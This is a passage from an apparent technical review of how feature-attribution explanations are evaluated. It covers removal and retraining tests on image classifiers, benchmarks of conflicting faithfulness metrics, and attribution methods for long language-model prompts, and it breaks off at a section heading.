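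Zhu and colleagues ran a detector of off-distribution images on the altered images from deletion and insertion tests of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The detector distinguished them from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The output curves were also erratic. For integrated gradients, Kendall's τ was only 0.22, where 1 means that confidence falls at every step and about 0 means that it shows no trend.

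The problem gets worse as the number of inputs, *d*, increases. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and we replace 10% of them with their mean. The sum of the squared values then drops by about 0.1*d*, while its normal variation between inputs is √(2*d*). The drop in units of that variation is

$$\frac{0.1\,d}{\sqrt{2d}} = 0.1\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

which is 0.22 for ten features, 2.2 for a thousand and 27 for the 150,528 colour values of a photograph. Removing the same fraction is hard to notice in a small table but makes the photograph unmistakably abnormal.

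A random control can correct for some of the damage that removal itself causes. *ICE* (2026) compares the features an explanation selects with randomly chosen ones under the same removal rule, so damage common to both cancels out. The comparison can also show that an explanation is worse than random, which the raw deletion score cannot show.

The cancellation is complete only if both removals are equally unfamiliar to the network, and on images they often aren't. Blacking out a random 10% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph creates about 18,000 boundaries between a black pixel and an untouched neighbour, while blacking out a square of the same area creates about 280. A network that responds to edges will react very differently to the two, so a fair control for a compact map would be a randomly placed patch of the same shape.

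### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They deleted the pixels that an attribution method scored highest from every image in a dataset, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Deleted regions are not unfamiliar input for the new network, because it was trained on images that contain them. If accuracy still falls, the deleted pixels must have carried information about the label. Many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

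*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this finding on three image datasets. With 90% of the features removed, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random. Cai and colleagues blame the test, mainly because it leaves in place features with negative scores, which can still contain a lot of information about the label.

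Suppose a classifier gives "cat", "dog" and "car" equal scores, and a furry texture then adds 1 to the score for cat and 3 to the score for dog. The softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities, lowers the probability of cat from 0.33 to 0.11. The texture therefore counts against "cat", although it is good evidence that the picture does not show a car. ROAR deletes the positive features first, so the texture remains and the new network learns to recognise cats from it.

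The shape of the deleted region can also leak the label. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a boat, it leaves a boat-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognise boats by the shape of the hole. Random deletion doesn't leak the label this way, so it is a hard control to beat. ROAD, a later version by Rong and colleagues, fills the holes with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels to hide their outlines.

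Leakage through shape probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed features by the absolute size of their scores. The mask still depended on the image, but accuracy fell 6% below that of random removal, as one would expect if the negative features had been the main problem.

ROAR's deeper weakness is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained, and neither change fixes this. Suppose a hospital's X-ray classifier relies only on a watermark, although the lungs also show signs of the disease. A correct attribution highlights the watermark. When ROAR deletes the watermark and retrains, the new network learns to use the lungs instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.

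Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-scoring features and deleting the rest. The correct attribution would then do well, since the watermark alone would be enough for high accuracy, but a wrong attribution that highlighted the lungs would also do well. To stay closer to the original model, their fastest version retrains only the last layer, on 10% of the training data, and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

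This version ranked integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and plain gradients on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues take the result as support for the test because they expected that order from theory, but the test should also have checked that theory. The expected order also did not hold on a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, where the area between the curves for keeping and removing the top features was 3 for integrated gradients and 14 for SmoothGrad. Adding noise along the integration path raised the area for integrated gradients to 30.

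Another way to make inputs with removed features familiar to a model is to fine-tune it on such inputs before explaining its predictions. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with partly masked text. The masked texts consistently passed a statistical test for being in-distribution only after this training. Passing doesn't prove that a text is in-distribution, because such a test can only reject that hypothesis. The explanations describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, so this approach suits developers who plan to deploy the fine-tuned version.

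#### Removing a direction instead of pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to deleting whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One method gives the scores (1, 2, 0) and another gives (2, 1, 0). The first set of scores matches the real difference better. But either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy falls only after ROAR has deleted both, and the two methods get the same result. ROAR's result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

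GOAR instead treats the scores as a direction and moves each input a certain distance against it. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data, then removes unnatural traces of the move. GOAR then retrains the classifier and counts the examples that the classifier has misclassified at any distance tried so far. The count is cumulative because a large enough move can make the classes distinguishable again.

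Park and colleagues tested this on data with 64 features and two classes, where every feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. As they mixed more noise into the correct direction, GOAR's result worsened, while ROAR's and ROAD's stayed the same.

The results are flat because a single feature of this kind is enough to classify a calculated 96.6% of examples correctly, so ROAR can delete 63 of the 64 features and barely reduce accuracy. Data with many redundant inputs can make a pixel-by-pixel test uninformative in this way, whichever attribution method is being tested.

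But the example also favors GOAR. All 64 features matter equally, so no ranking of them is better than another, and a test of rankings should give a tie. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

They also compared the tests with *OpenXAI*. On a dataset of adult incomes, GOAR's results had a correlation of 0.97 with the overlap between each method's top features and the correct ones, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.75. This probably overstates GOAR's advantage, because *OpenXAI*'s correct answers for logistic regression are proportional to the gradient, and GOAR also gives better scores to feature lists that resemble the gradient. In GOAR's tests on real data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently ranked highest.

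GOAR depends on the diffusion model, which takes three to four minutes on one graphics card each time it cleans all of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Retraining takes additional time. Park and colleagues warn that the diffusion model may miss unnatural traces that vary slowly across the image. Without the cleaning step, every method scored below random on GOAR, as it had on ROAR and ROAD.

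### More realistic replacements

Zhu and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and try to make the altered images realistic. Their test, FUD, keeps the top-scoring pixels exactly as they are, fills the rest with noise, and uses a diffusion model to turn the noise into a plausible picture. An attribution method is good if the pixels it retains keep the classifier confident in the original class *y*.

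An ordinary diffusion model could spoil this test. Given the ears of a cat, it might paint in the rest of the animal and so restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. FUD therefore changes the fill in the direction

$$\nabla \log P(x) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x)$$

where the first term pulls it towards realistic images and the second pushes it away from class *y*. The classifier under test supplies the second term. Its gradient means little on noise, so FUD uses it only for the last 5% of the steps.

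On ResNet-50, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 for deletion and insertion to 0.69 for FUD. FUD's altered images are therefore more realistic, but the detector can still identify many of them. The curves also became smoother, with τ for integrated gradients rising from 0.22 to 0.69. A smooth curve is easier to read but may not rank methods correctly, since a test that slowly faded the whole image would also produce a smooth curve, even for random scores.

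Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's images score much better on standard measures of image quality. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, was 25 decibels for FUD and 10 for deletion and insertion. But this ratio measures how closely an altered image resembles the original, and too much resemblance is a problem in a removal test. With half of the pixels retained, FUD's images are almost indistinguishable from the originals. If the retained pixels are scattered, most of the missing content can be inferred from them, so the diffusion model may have restored the deleted information.

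The push away from class *y* is supposed to prevent this, but it follows the classifier's gradient, as methods for making adversarial examples do. The fill could therefore lower confidence through changes that have little to do with the missing content. Zhu and colleagues decline to test the unimportant features separately because the push would amplify adversarial effects. FUD also takes a few seconds per image for every removal level, whereas painting pixels black is almost instantaneous.

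Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use adversarial examples deliberately. They first make an adversarial copy of the whole input, with changes just large enough to reduce the model's accuracy to about chance. Then they swap values from this copy into the original, either for the most relevant features first or for the least relevant first. The score is the average gap between the two accuracy curves, divided by the accuracy lost when every feature is swapped:

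$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{Acc}(\text{least relevant } k \text{ swapped}) - \text{Acc}(\text{most relevant } k \text{ swapped})}{\text{Acc}(\text{original}) - \text{Acc}(\text{all swapped})}$$

The test produces no black patches and needs neither retraining nor a diffusion model. Hsieh and colleagues compared it with setting features to zero and with interpolating them from neighbouring values, on nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings.

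| Data | Best method under AIM | Best under interpolation | Best under zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound waveforms | Absolute gradient | Absolute integrated gradients | Absolute integrated gradients |
| Sound spectrograms | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| Brain recordings, by location | Squared SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
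| Brain recordings, by time | Squared SmoothGrad | Absolute gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
| Brain recordings, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The method that ranked best under AIM never ranked best under interpolation or replacement with zeros. On spectrograms, the methods that ranked best under those two rules were among the worst under AIM. A researcher who reports results for only one replacement rule could therefore reach a conclusion that another rule would reverse.

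The evidence that AIM is the most reliable of the three is weaker. Hsieh and colleagues report that random scores usually gave a gap closer to zero under AIM, which they interpret as less bias. But if the features are put in a new random order for each input, the top *k* and bottom *k* are both random sets, so the expected gap is zero under every replacement rule. Nonzero gaps would then mostly be sampling noise.

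They also ranked the attribution methods twice, once by swapping the most relevant features first and once by swapping the least relevant first. The two rankings agreed best under AIM in 30 of 48 configurations, under interpolation in 10, and under zeros in 8. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a biased rule can also be consistent.

AIM may also favour certain methods. The adversarial copy moves each feature in its most damaging direction by a roughly similar amount ε, so swapping in feature *i* raises the model's error by approximately ε|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient of that error. An attribution that ranks features by absolute gradient should then do well almost automatically. Four of the five winners on sounds and brain recordings fit this prediction because they use the absolute or squared size of a gradient or a smoothed gradient. But on images, the plain gradient did worst, even though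 its map used absolute values. The approximation holds only for small changes, and the copy has to differ enough to ruin the model's accuracy.

### Metrics that rank methods in conflicting orders

One response to an unreliable test is to use many tests. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. It covers photographs, medical scans, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, with a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics, including insertion, deletion, ROAD and infidelity, measure faithfulness. The others measure how stable or simple the explanations are.

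Klein and colleagues asked whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on each method's rank. For each method, they tested whether its ranks varied less between metrics than random ranks would, using up to nine combinations of an image dataset and a network.

| Method | Share of combinations with better agreement than random ranks |
|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 |
| Gradient | 0.67 |
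| LIME | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 |
| Occlusion | 0 |
| Average over all 17 methods | 0.44 |

For occlusion, the faithfulness metrics never agreed detectably more often than chance. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, was the best method overall.

The spread of the ranks shows the size of the disagreement more clearly. On ResNet-50, where 14 of the methods apply, a method's rank had an average standard deviation of 3.35 between faithfulness metrics, compared with 4.03 for completely random ranks. The metrics therefore share only a little information. With only 11 metrics per test, the tests may also have missed some real agreement, so a low share in the table doesn't prove that the metrics are unrelated.

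The choice of network or dataset made little difference to the average spread, so switching to another common architecture is unlikely to solve the problem. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each metric by their median score over models and datasets, then averaging the ranks over many metrics. This prevents a metric with large values from dominating. However, averaging cancels only errors that differ between metrics, and many of these metrics hide parts of the input in similar ways.

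There are far more metrics than LATEC could include. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 individual metrics. *Unifying VXAI* organises the groups by the type of explanation they apply to, the information they need and the quality they measure. Faithfulness is one of seven qualities, which also include plausibility, brevity and computational efficiency.

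With this much choice, a researcher can easily find a metric that favors a particular method. Suppose 14 methods are equally good and the winner on each metric is chosen independently at random. A given method then has a 56% chance of winning on at least one of 11 metrics, and a 95% chance with 41. Real metrics are not independent, so the true chances are lower, but a win on a metric that researchers chose after seeing the results is weak evidence that the method is better. They can avoid this problem by naming the metric and the replacement rule before running the comparison.

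### Testing a method with its own baseline

A removal test can be circular if it removes features the same way as the method it evaluates. Leave-one-out is the simplest case. In the five-feature model, its scores are (0, 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0), because removing either redundant feature alone changes nothing. If the infidelity metric removes one feature at a time and uses the same baseline, leave-one-out gets an infidelity of zero, the best possible score, by definition.

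| Features removed at once | Infidelity of leave-one-out | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |

Leave-one-out performs better than Shapley values when the test removes one or two features, but worse when it removes three. An evaluator could therefore favor either method by choosing how many features to remove.

Integrated gradients has a similar advantage when its baseline is black and the test paints pixels black. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the photograph and its output on a black image, and deletion measures how the output changes as the photograph is turned into that same black image. SmoothGrad has no baseline that could match the test in this way. Cai and colleagues' comparison has this problem because its altered images used the integrated gradients baseline to represent missing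 features.

Cai and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that a score computed against black describes the effect of replacing a pixel with black, so testing it with blurred pixels would penalise it for not describing the effect of blurring. This is a fair point when checking whether software computes a score accurately. It is less convincing when comparing methods, because the test matches the definitions of only some of them. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and anyone who runs a removal test has to decide again what it means for a feature to be absent.

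A fairer comparison would test each of several baselines with each of several replacement rules and report every combination. If integrated gradients with a black baseline scored best only when the test also replaced pixels with black, its advantage would come from using black for both. Scoring best with blurred and interpolated pixels as well would be better evidence that the method had found features the model relies on.

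Circularity can also be deliberate. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang, who optimized the deletion score directly by searching for the order of removal that changes the output most. Such an order can get an excellent score because of how the network reacts to strange inputs, even if it doesn't explain the original prediction.

### What a good removal score establishes

If a method beats a matched random control by more than the sampling error, the test shows that replacing the method's top-ranked features under the stated rule changes this model's output more, on average over the test inputs, than replacing the same number of random features. This is useful to someone deciding which parts of a scan to inspect first.

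Deletion and insertion don't validate the sizes of the scores. They give the same result for (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0) as for (3, 2, 100, 1, 0) if ties go to the lower-numbered feature, although the second list makes x₃ look far more important than the other features. Someone who plans to tell a loan applicant that income counted twice as much as debt needs a test that uses the sizes, such as infidelity.

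A method can also have a good average score but explain many individual inputs badly. In the five-feature example, a method that gave the best deletion order for 60% of inputs and a random order for the rest would have an average area of about 0.49. This is still better than the sparse list's 0.54, but 40% of the method's explanations would be worthless. Reporting the share of inputs on which a method beats its control would reveal this.

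Removal scores also can't show how a model responds to small changes in a feature, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues studied. In the earlier models A and B, replacing the feature *t* with its baseline lowers both outputs by exactly 1, so every test that does this gives the same result for both models. But a slight increase in *t* moves their outputs in opposite directions.

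## Removal tests on language models with long prompts

Removal is the natural change to test on a language model because a word is either in a prompt or not, and can't be varied slightly like a pixel's brightness. It also matches questions users ask, such as whether the answer would be the same without a certain document. A long prompt can contain hundreds of sentences or thousands of words, each of which can get a score.

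### Words or sentences

Whoever runs the test chooses the unit, which determines the number of features, *d*. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give an example of a 146-word prompt that asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. According to one sentence in the prompt, Martha Coolidge directed the film, so the answer is four. With words as features, this prompt has about 9 × 10⁴³ coalitions. If the text has seven sentences and each is a feature, there are only 128 coalitions, so exact Shapley values take 128 model calls.

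Removing the sentence about Coolidge takes away the film's title, year and director together, so its score can't show which of these the model used. Removing only "Martha" isolates the effect of the name, but many single words get low scores because the model can guess them from the neighbouring words. Without "directed", for example, the words "film by Martha Coolidge" still identify the director.

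*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) scores sentences rather than words because a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a word is ambiguous on its own. Sentence scores suit someone who wants to know which statement an answer relied on. They are less useful for debugging an instruction, because they can't show whether the model took account of the word "not".

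### Finding combinations of words

For the review "Her acting never fails to impress", suppose a classifier outputs 1 (positive) if "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and −1 if only one is present. Both words then have a Shapley value of zero, although together they determine the output.

Listing every combination soon becomes impossible. Twenty inputs have 1,350 combinations of up to three, while 1,000 inputs have about 167 million. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, note that the standard benchmark for interaction methods stops at 20 features. Their own method finds the important combinations without listing the rest. It starts from the Fourier representation of the output,

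$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

where *m* marks the words that stay in the prompt, *k* marks the words in a combination, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts the words that are in both. The coefficient F(k) measures how much the combination matters. In the review, the pair "never" and "fails" has a coefficient of 1 and every other coefficient is zero.

SPEX first runs the model on 256 masked prompts, chosen to sort all the coefficients into 256 bins. It can compute the total in each bin but not the individual coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most of those will be the only large one in their bin.

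The next step identifies which combination a large coefficient belongs to. SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of words switched from present to missing or from missing to present. This changes the sign of a coefficient if its combination contains an odd number of the switched words. After about 50 repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the combination. The switched sets come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the combination when smaller coefficients in the same bin have flipped a few signs.

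SPEX does this with three different random sortings. When it finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins that contain it in the other sortings, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new coefficients. The whole procedure takes 39,168 model calls for 467 to 973 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts across 10,000 new random masks.

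| Data and unit | Inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best interaction method that could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, words | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 | None |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | None |
| DROP (questions about a passage), words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | None |
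| HotpotQA (questions about several articles), sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | None |

A negative R² means that the explanation predicts worse than always guessing the average output. SHAP's R² is negative partly because Shapley values have to add up to the output on the full prompt, whereas R² here measures accuracy on prompts with about half of their words missing. A random mask on a 1,000-word prompt keeps 500 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the test contains nothing close to the original prompt. SPEX also did better than LIME and SHAP when Kang and colleagues removed the most important features from the full prompt, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

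The film-review results near 1,000 words need some caution because they come from DistilBERT, a small classifier that normally reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the team cut off longer reviews, many of the masked words never reached the model, and it had far fewer inputs than the table suggests.

### Fewer calls with ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of calls by also assuming that an important combination usually contains smaller important combinations. They tested this on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. They removed each word in turn from every combination with a large coefficient, and the smaller combination also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. But both tests used encoder models, which do not generate text, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

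ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the prompt and runs the language model on each masked prompt. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output from the mask. The trees' Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients that exclude the splitting word, and half their difference gives those that include it. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

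Butler and colleagues report that this matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls. Total time fell less, about threefold on the reviews and fivefold on the captions. ProxySPEX also predicted the output 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one score per feature.

The tenfold saving may not hold for prompts with more features. Butler and colleagues used between two and eight times *d* log₂*d* calls, and their text prompts had at most 512 features (words or sentences). For 1,000 features, even the low end of that range is about 20,000 calls, nearly half of what SPEX uses.

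### If many words matter

SPEX needs the output to depend on few combinations of words, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. It can fail even without complicated interactions, such as when a model just adds up 1,000 words with equal weights. Each bin then contains about four large coefficients, but SPEX can read a coefficient only when it is alone in its bin. By my calculation from the bin sizes, SPEX would recover about 7% of the words, even if it subtracted the ones it had already found. An ordinary linear regression would recover all of them with about 1,000 calls to the model.

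ProxySPEX has a different weakness, in that it can miss words whose effects cancel out on average. In the review example, removing only "never" raises the output half the time and lowers it half the time, depending on whether "fails" is present. Its average effect is zero, so a tree that picks one word at a time gains nothing by picking it first. Butler and colleagues confirmed the problem by showing that the trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-feature combinations with no smaller combinations inside them.

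A low R² on new masks gives some warning of both failures. On the longest DROP passages, SPEX left 45% of the variation unexplained, so its list of combinations for those passages is at best partial, and the model may have used words that aren't on the list.

### Following the reasoning between prompt and answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A sentence in the prompt can affect the answer through these steps even if it has no direct effect. Walker and Ewetz point out that common attribution methods discard such indirect effects. Suppose 80% of an answer's attribution goes to a reasoning step that came from sentence 1, and 20% goes directly to sentence 2. The common methods drop the 80% and credit only sentence 2.

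Their method, CAGE, first uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of all earlier sentences on each generated sentence. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the matrix *W* holds these scores, the total influence along all paths is

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I-W)^{-1}$$

where each further power of *W* covers paths with one more step. In the example, sentence 1 now gets 0.8 and sentence 2 gets 0.2.

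Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured the probability of the original output. With 500 examples per dataset, CAGE did better than the direct scores in every comparison. The area under the deletion curve was 16% lower on average for maths problems, and 11% lower for questions that require several facts and for a task of repeating facts from a list. The lists had only nine facts, so these results give little evidence about very long prompts.

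A second test added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. It checked whether each original sentence got between 50% and 150% of the score it would have if the total were divided equally among the original sentences. The test used 500 examples for some attribution methods and 250 for others. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. But evenly spread scores do well on this measure. Walker and Ewetz show an example in which original and irrelevant sentences alternate. With three original sentences and two irrelevant ones, a score of 0.2 for every sentence would give a perfect result, because the accepted range is 0.17 to 0.5. The deletion test is therefore better evidence for CAGE.

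The rescaling distributes a full unit of credit over the earlier text for every generated sentence, even if the model could have written that sentence without the prompt. Because CAGE discards negative scores, it also can't show that an instruction correctly made some output less likely.

### Why a model chose the wrong word

Negative scores are central to the method in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. It uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits (their raw scores before softmax) to the tokens in the prompt. A prompt token with a positive score favoured the error, and one with a negative score favoured the correct token.

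One prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The word "commas" should have had a clearly negative score, which it had in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures on four benchmarks. They analysed only cases where they could identify the first wrong token and where replacing it put the model back on a correct path.

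| Benchmark | Failures | Share usable | Average prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 (tasks for software agents) | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

For most of the usable cases outside MATH, Tan and colleagues could see a reason for the error in the prompt scores, most often too little weight on a relevant token. Many MATH errors remained unexplained even after they traced the scores through the network's layers. One was an arithmetic mistake that was not caused by any word in the prompt. The model had correctly begun 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 but continued with 0 instead of 1.

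These results cover about 196 of the 926 failures. The selection leaves out errors that build up over several steps, which are probably common in long agent tasks. The explanations also depend on people reading coloured text while knowing which words should have mattered, so a plausible but wrong pattern could persuade them. A removal test provides some independent support. On average, masking about two of the top-scoring tokens stopped the model from producing the wrong token, though it didn't necessarily produce the right one instead.

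### When the information is also in the weights

A model may have learned the contents of a document in the prompt during training. Removing the document then changes the output little, so the document's score is close to zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual for an old version of pandas, a programming library. The manual correctly says that a certain command works, but a model that learned the command in training can answer without the manual.

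The document and the model's weights hold copies of the same information, like the two redundant features in the earlier five-feature model, which shared the credit equally. But a removal test can't remove the copy in the weights, so every coalition includes it and the document's Shapley value is also zero.

Trinh and colleagues built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each question comes with six passages, three from documents used to fine-tune the model and three from documents left out. They compared the rankings that four attribution methods produced before and after fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical and two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32.

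They also tested whether the scores could show which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, and report that no method did so reliably. The labels are also imperfect, because the models' original training may already have included some of the passages left out of the fine-tuning.

Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should score highly even if the model already knows its content. A score near zero is correct under the definition of faithfulness used here if removing the passage changes nothing. The disagreement is about what the scores should measure. Someone checking which passage supports an answer can compare the passages with the answer, but finding what caused the answer requires the removal test. Running the question with no documents also helps find the cause, because if the answer stays the same, low scores don't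 show that the documents are irrelevant.

### Measuring how much an answer changed

A classifier's output is a number, but a chatbot asked again after a removal may write a different and equally fluent text. Most of these studies avoid comparing texts by keeping the original answer *y* fixed and calculating its log-probability under the shortened prompt *x*:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

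In entailment scoring, an alternative method, the model writes a new answer and a second model judges whether that answer implies the original. Suppose the original answer is "Martha Coolidge", with a probability of 0.90 under the full prompt.

| What the model writes after the removal | New probability of the original wording | Change in log-probability | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Martha Coolidge" | 0.50 | −0.59 | Same answer |
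| "It was Martha Coolidge" | 0.09 | −2.30 | Same answer |
| The name of another director | 0.09 | −2.30 | Different answer |

The log-probability reflects the model's lower certainty in the first row, which entailment misses. But the last two rows show that the log-probability can't distinguish a new wording from a new answer. Entailment can if the second model judges correctly, but it is also noisy when the tested model samples its answers at random.

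Fixed answers cause two further problems. The model predicts each word given the earlier words of the original answer, so "Coolidge" may remain easy to predict after "Martha" even without the prompt's help. Small changes also add up in long answers. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the log-probability falls by 2.0, nearly as much as in the last row of the table. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but it can hide a single changed word that reverses the meaning.

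Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid most of this by measuring the probability of a single correct token, and they include a random ranking as a control. On Llama 3.1 8B, they removed tokens from the top of each ranking and averaged the probability over different amounts removed. For questions about a passage, the average was 51% for the random ranking, 50% for plain gradients and 18% for their own method, so the gradient ranking was no better than random. For film reviews, the average was 84% for the random ranking, and most methods were within five points of it. Many words in a review convey its verdict, so removing a few has little effect.

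Some companies' systems return only text, without log-probabilities. For this case, Rezaee and colleagues train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to recognise which sentences belong together. A second network learns from the first to pick the prompt sentences that explain a given output sentence, and needs no further calls to the language model. The method doesn't remove anything from the prompt when it explains an answer, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational. It could therefore select a sentence that fits the answer's topic even if the answer didn't depend on it.

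### Small models and frontier models

The results for SPEX, ProxySPEX, CAGE, contrastive attribution and overlapping knowledge come almost entirely from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly from models with 8 billion or fewer. None of these experiments used a current frontier model.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, is the only model in these tests that is not open. Kang and colleagues tested it on a single short prompt, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards this error. They suggest that it was following the familiar version of the puzzle.

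The only direct check was on Llama 3.2 3B, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark about stretching before pulling the lever. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

Larger models could change these results in either direction. A model that has memorized more information will depend less on documents in its prompt, which would make low scores harder to interpret. But if a model follows instructions better, it may depend more on a few decisive words, which would suit SPEX. The amount of computation required is an obstacle to testing this. If an average GAIA2 prompt had 600 sentences, the model would have to process about 480 million tokens for one SPEX explanation at the full setting.

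## Repeated runs with changed inputs, new seeds and retrained models

Besides running removal tests, researchers check whether attributions are stable. They edit the input slightly, change the attribution method's random seed or retrain the model, then rerun the method and compare the two lists of scores. A large difference counts against the method only if the model behaved the same way both times, which is often hard to establish.

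### Small edits to the input

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the input and taking the largest ratio among nearby inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, object that a network can reach the same answer for two similar inputs through different internal activity. A faithful explanation should then differ as well. They propose three measures of relative stability, of which the simplest is relative input stability:

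$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\|(e_x - e_{x'})/e_x\right\|}{\max\big(\left\|(x-x')/x\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here e_x is the list of scores for input *x*, and *x′* is a slightly noisy copy of *x* with the same predicted class. The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and ε_min prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in a hidden layer instead, and relative output stability divides by the change in the model's logits. Despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation.

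Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on three tabular datasets, using 100 inputs per dataset and 50 noisy copies of each input. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. Because SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies, it would be expected to do well on this test whether or not its scores are faithful.

These measures are hard to apply to models with many inputs. If every score changes by 10%, the Euclidean norm in the numerator is 0.1√*d*. For the same change in logits, relative output stability is therefore ten times worse with 1,000 features than with ten. Percentages also give great weight to scores near zero, which are usually common in high-dimensional explanations. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts ten times as much as a change from 1 to 1.1.

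Random copies also rarely find the worst case. In *d* dimensions, a random edit typically has only 1/√*d* of its length in any given direction, or 0.26% for a photograph with 150,528 values. Fifty copies will almost never include the most damaging edit, so the measured maximum can be far too low.

### Adding features to a selected set

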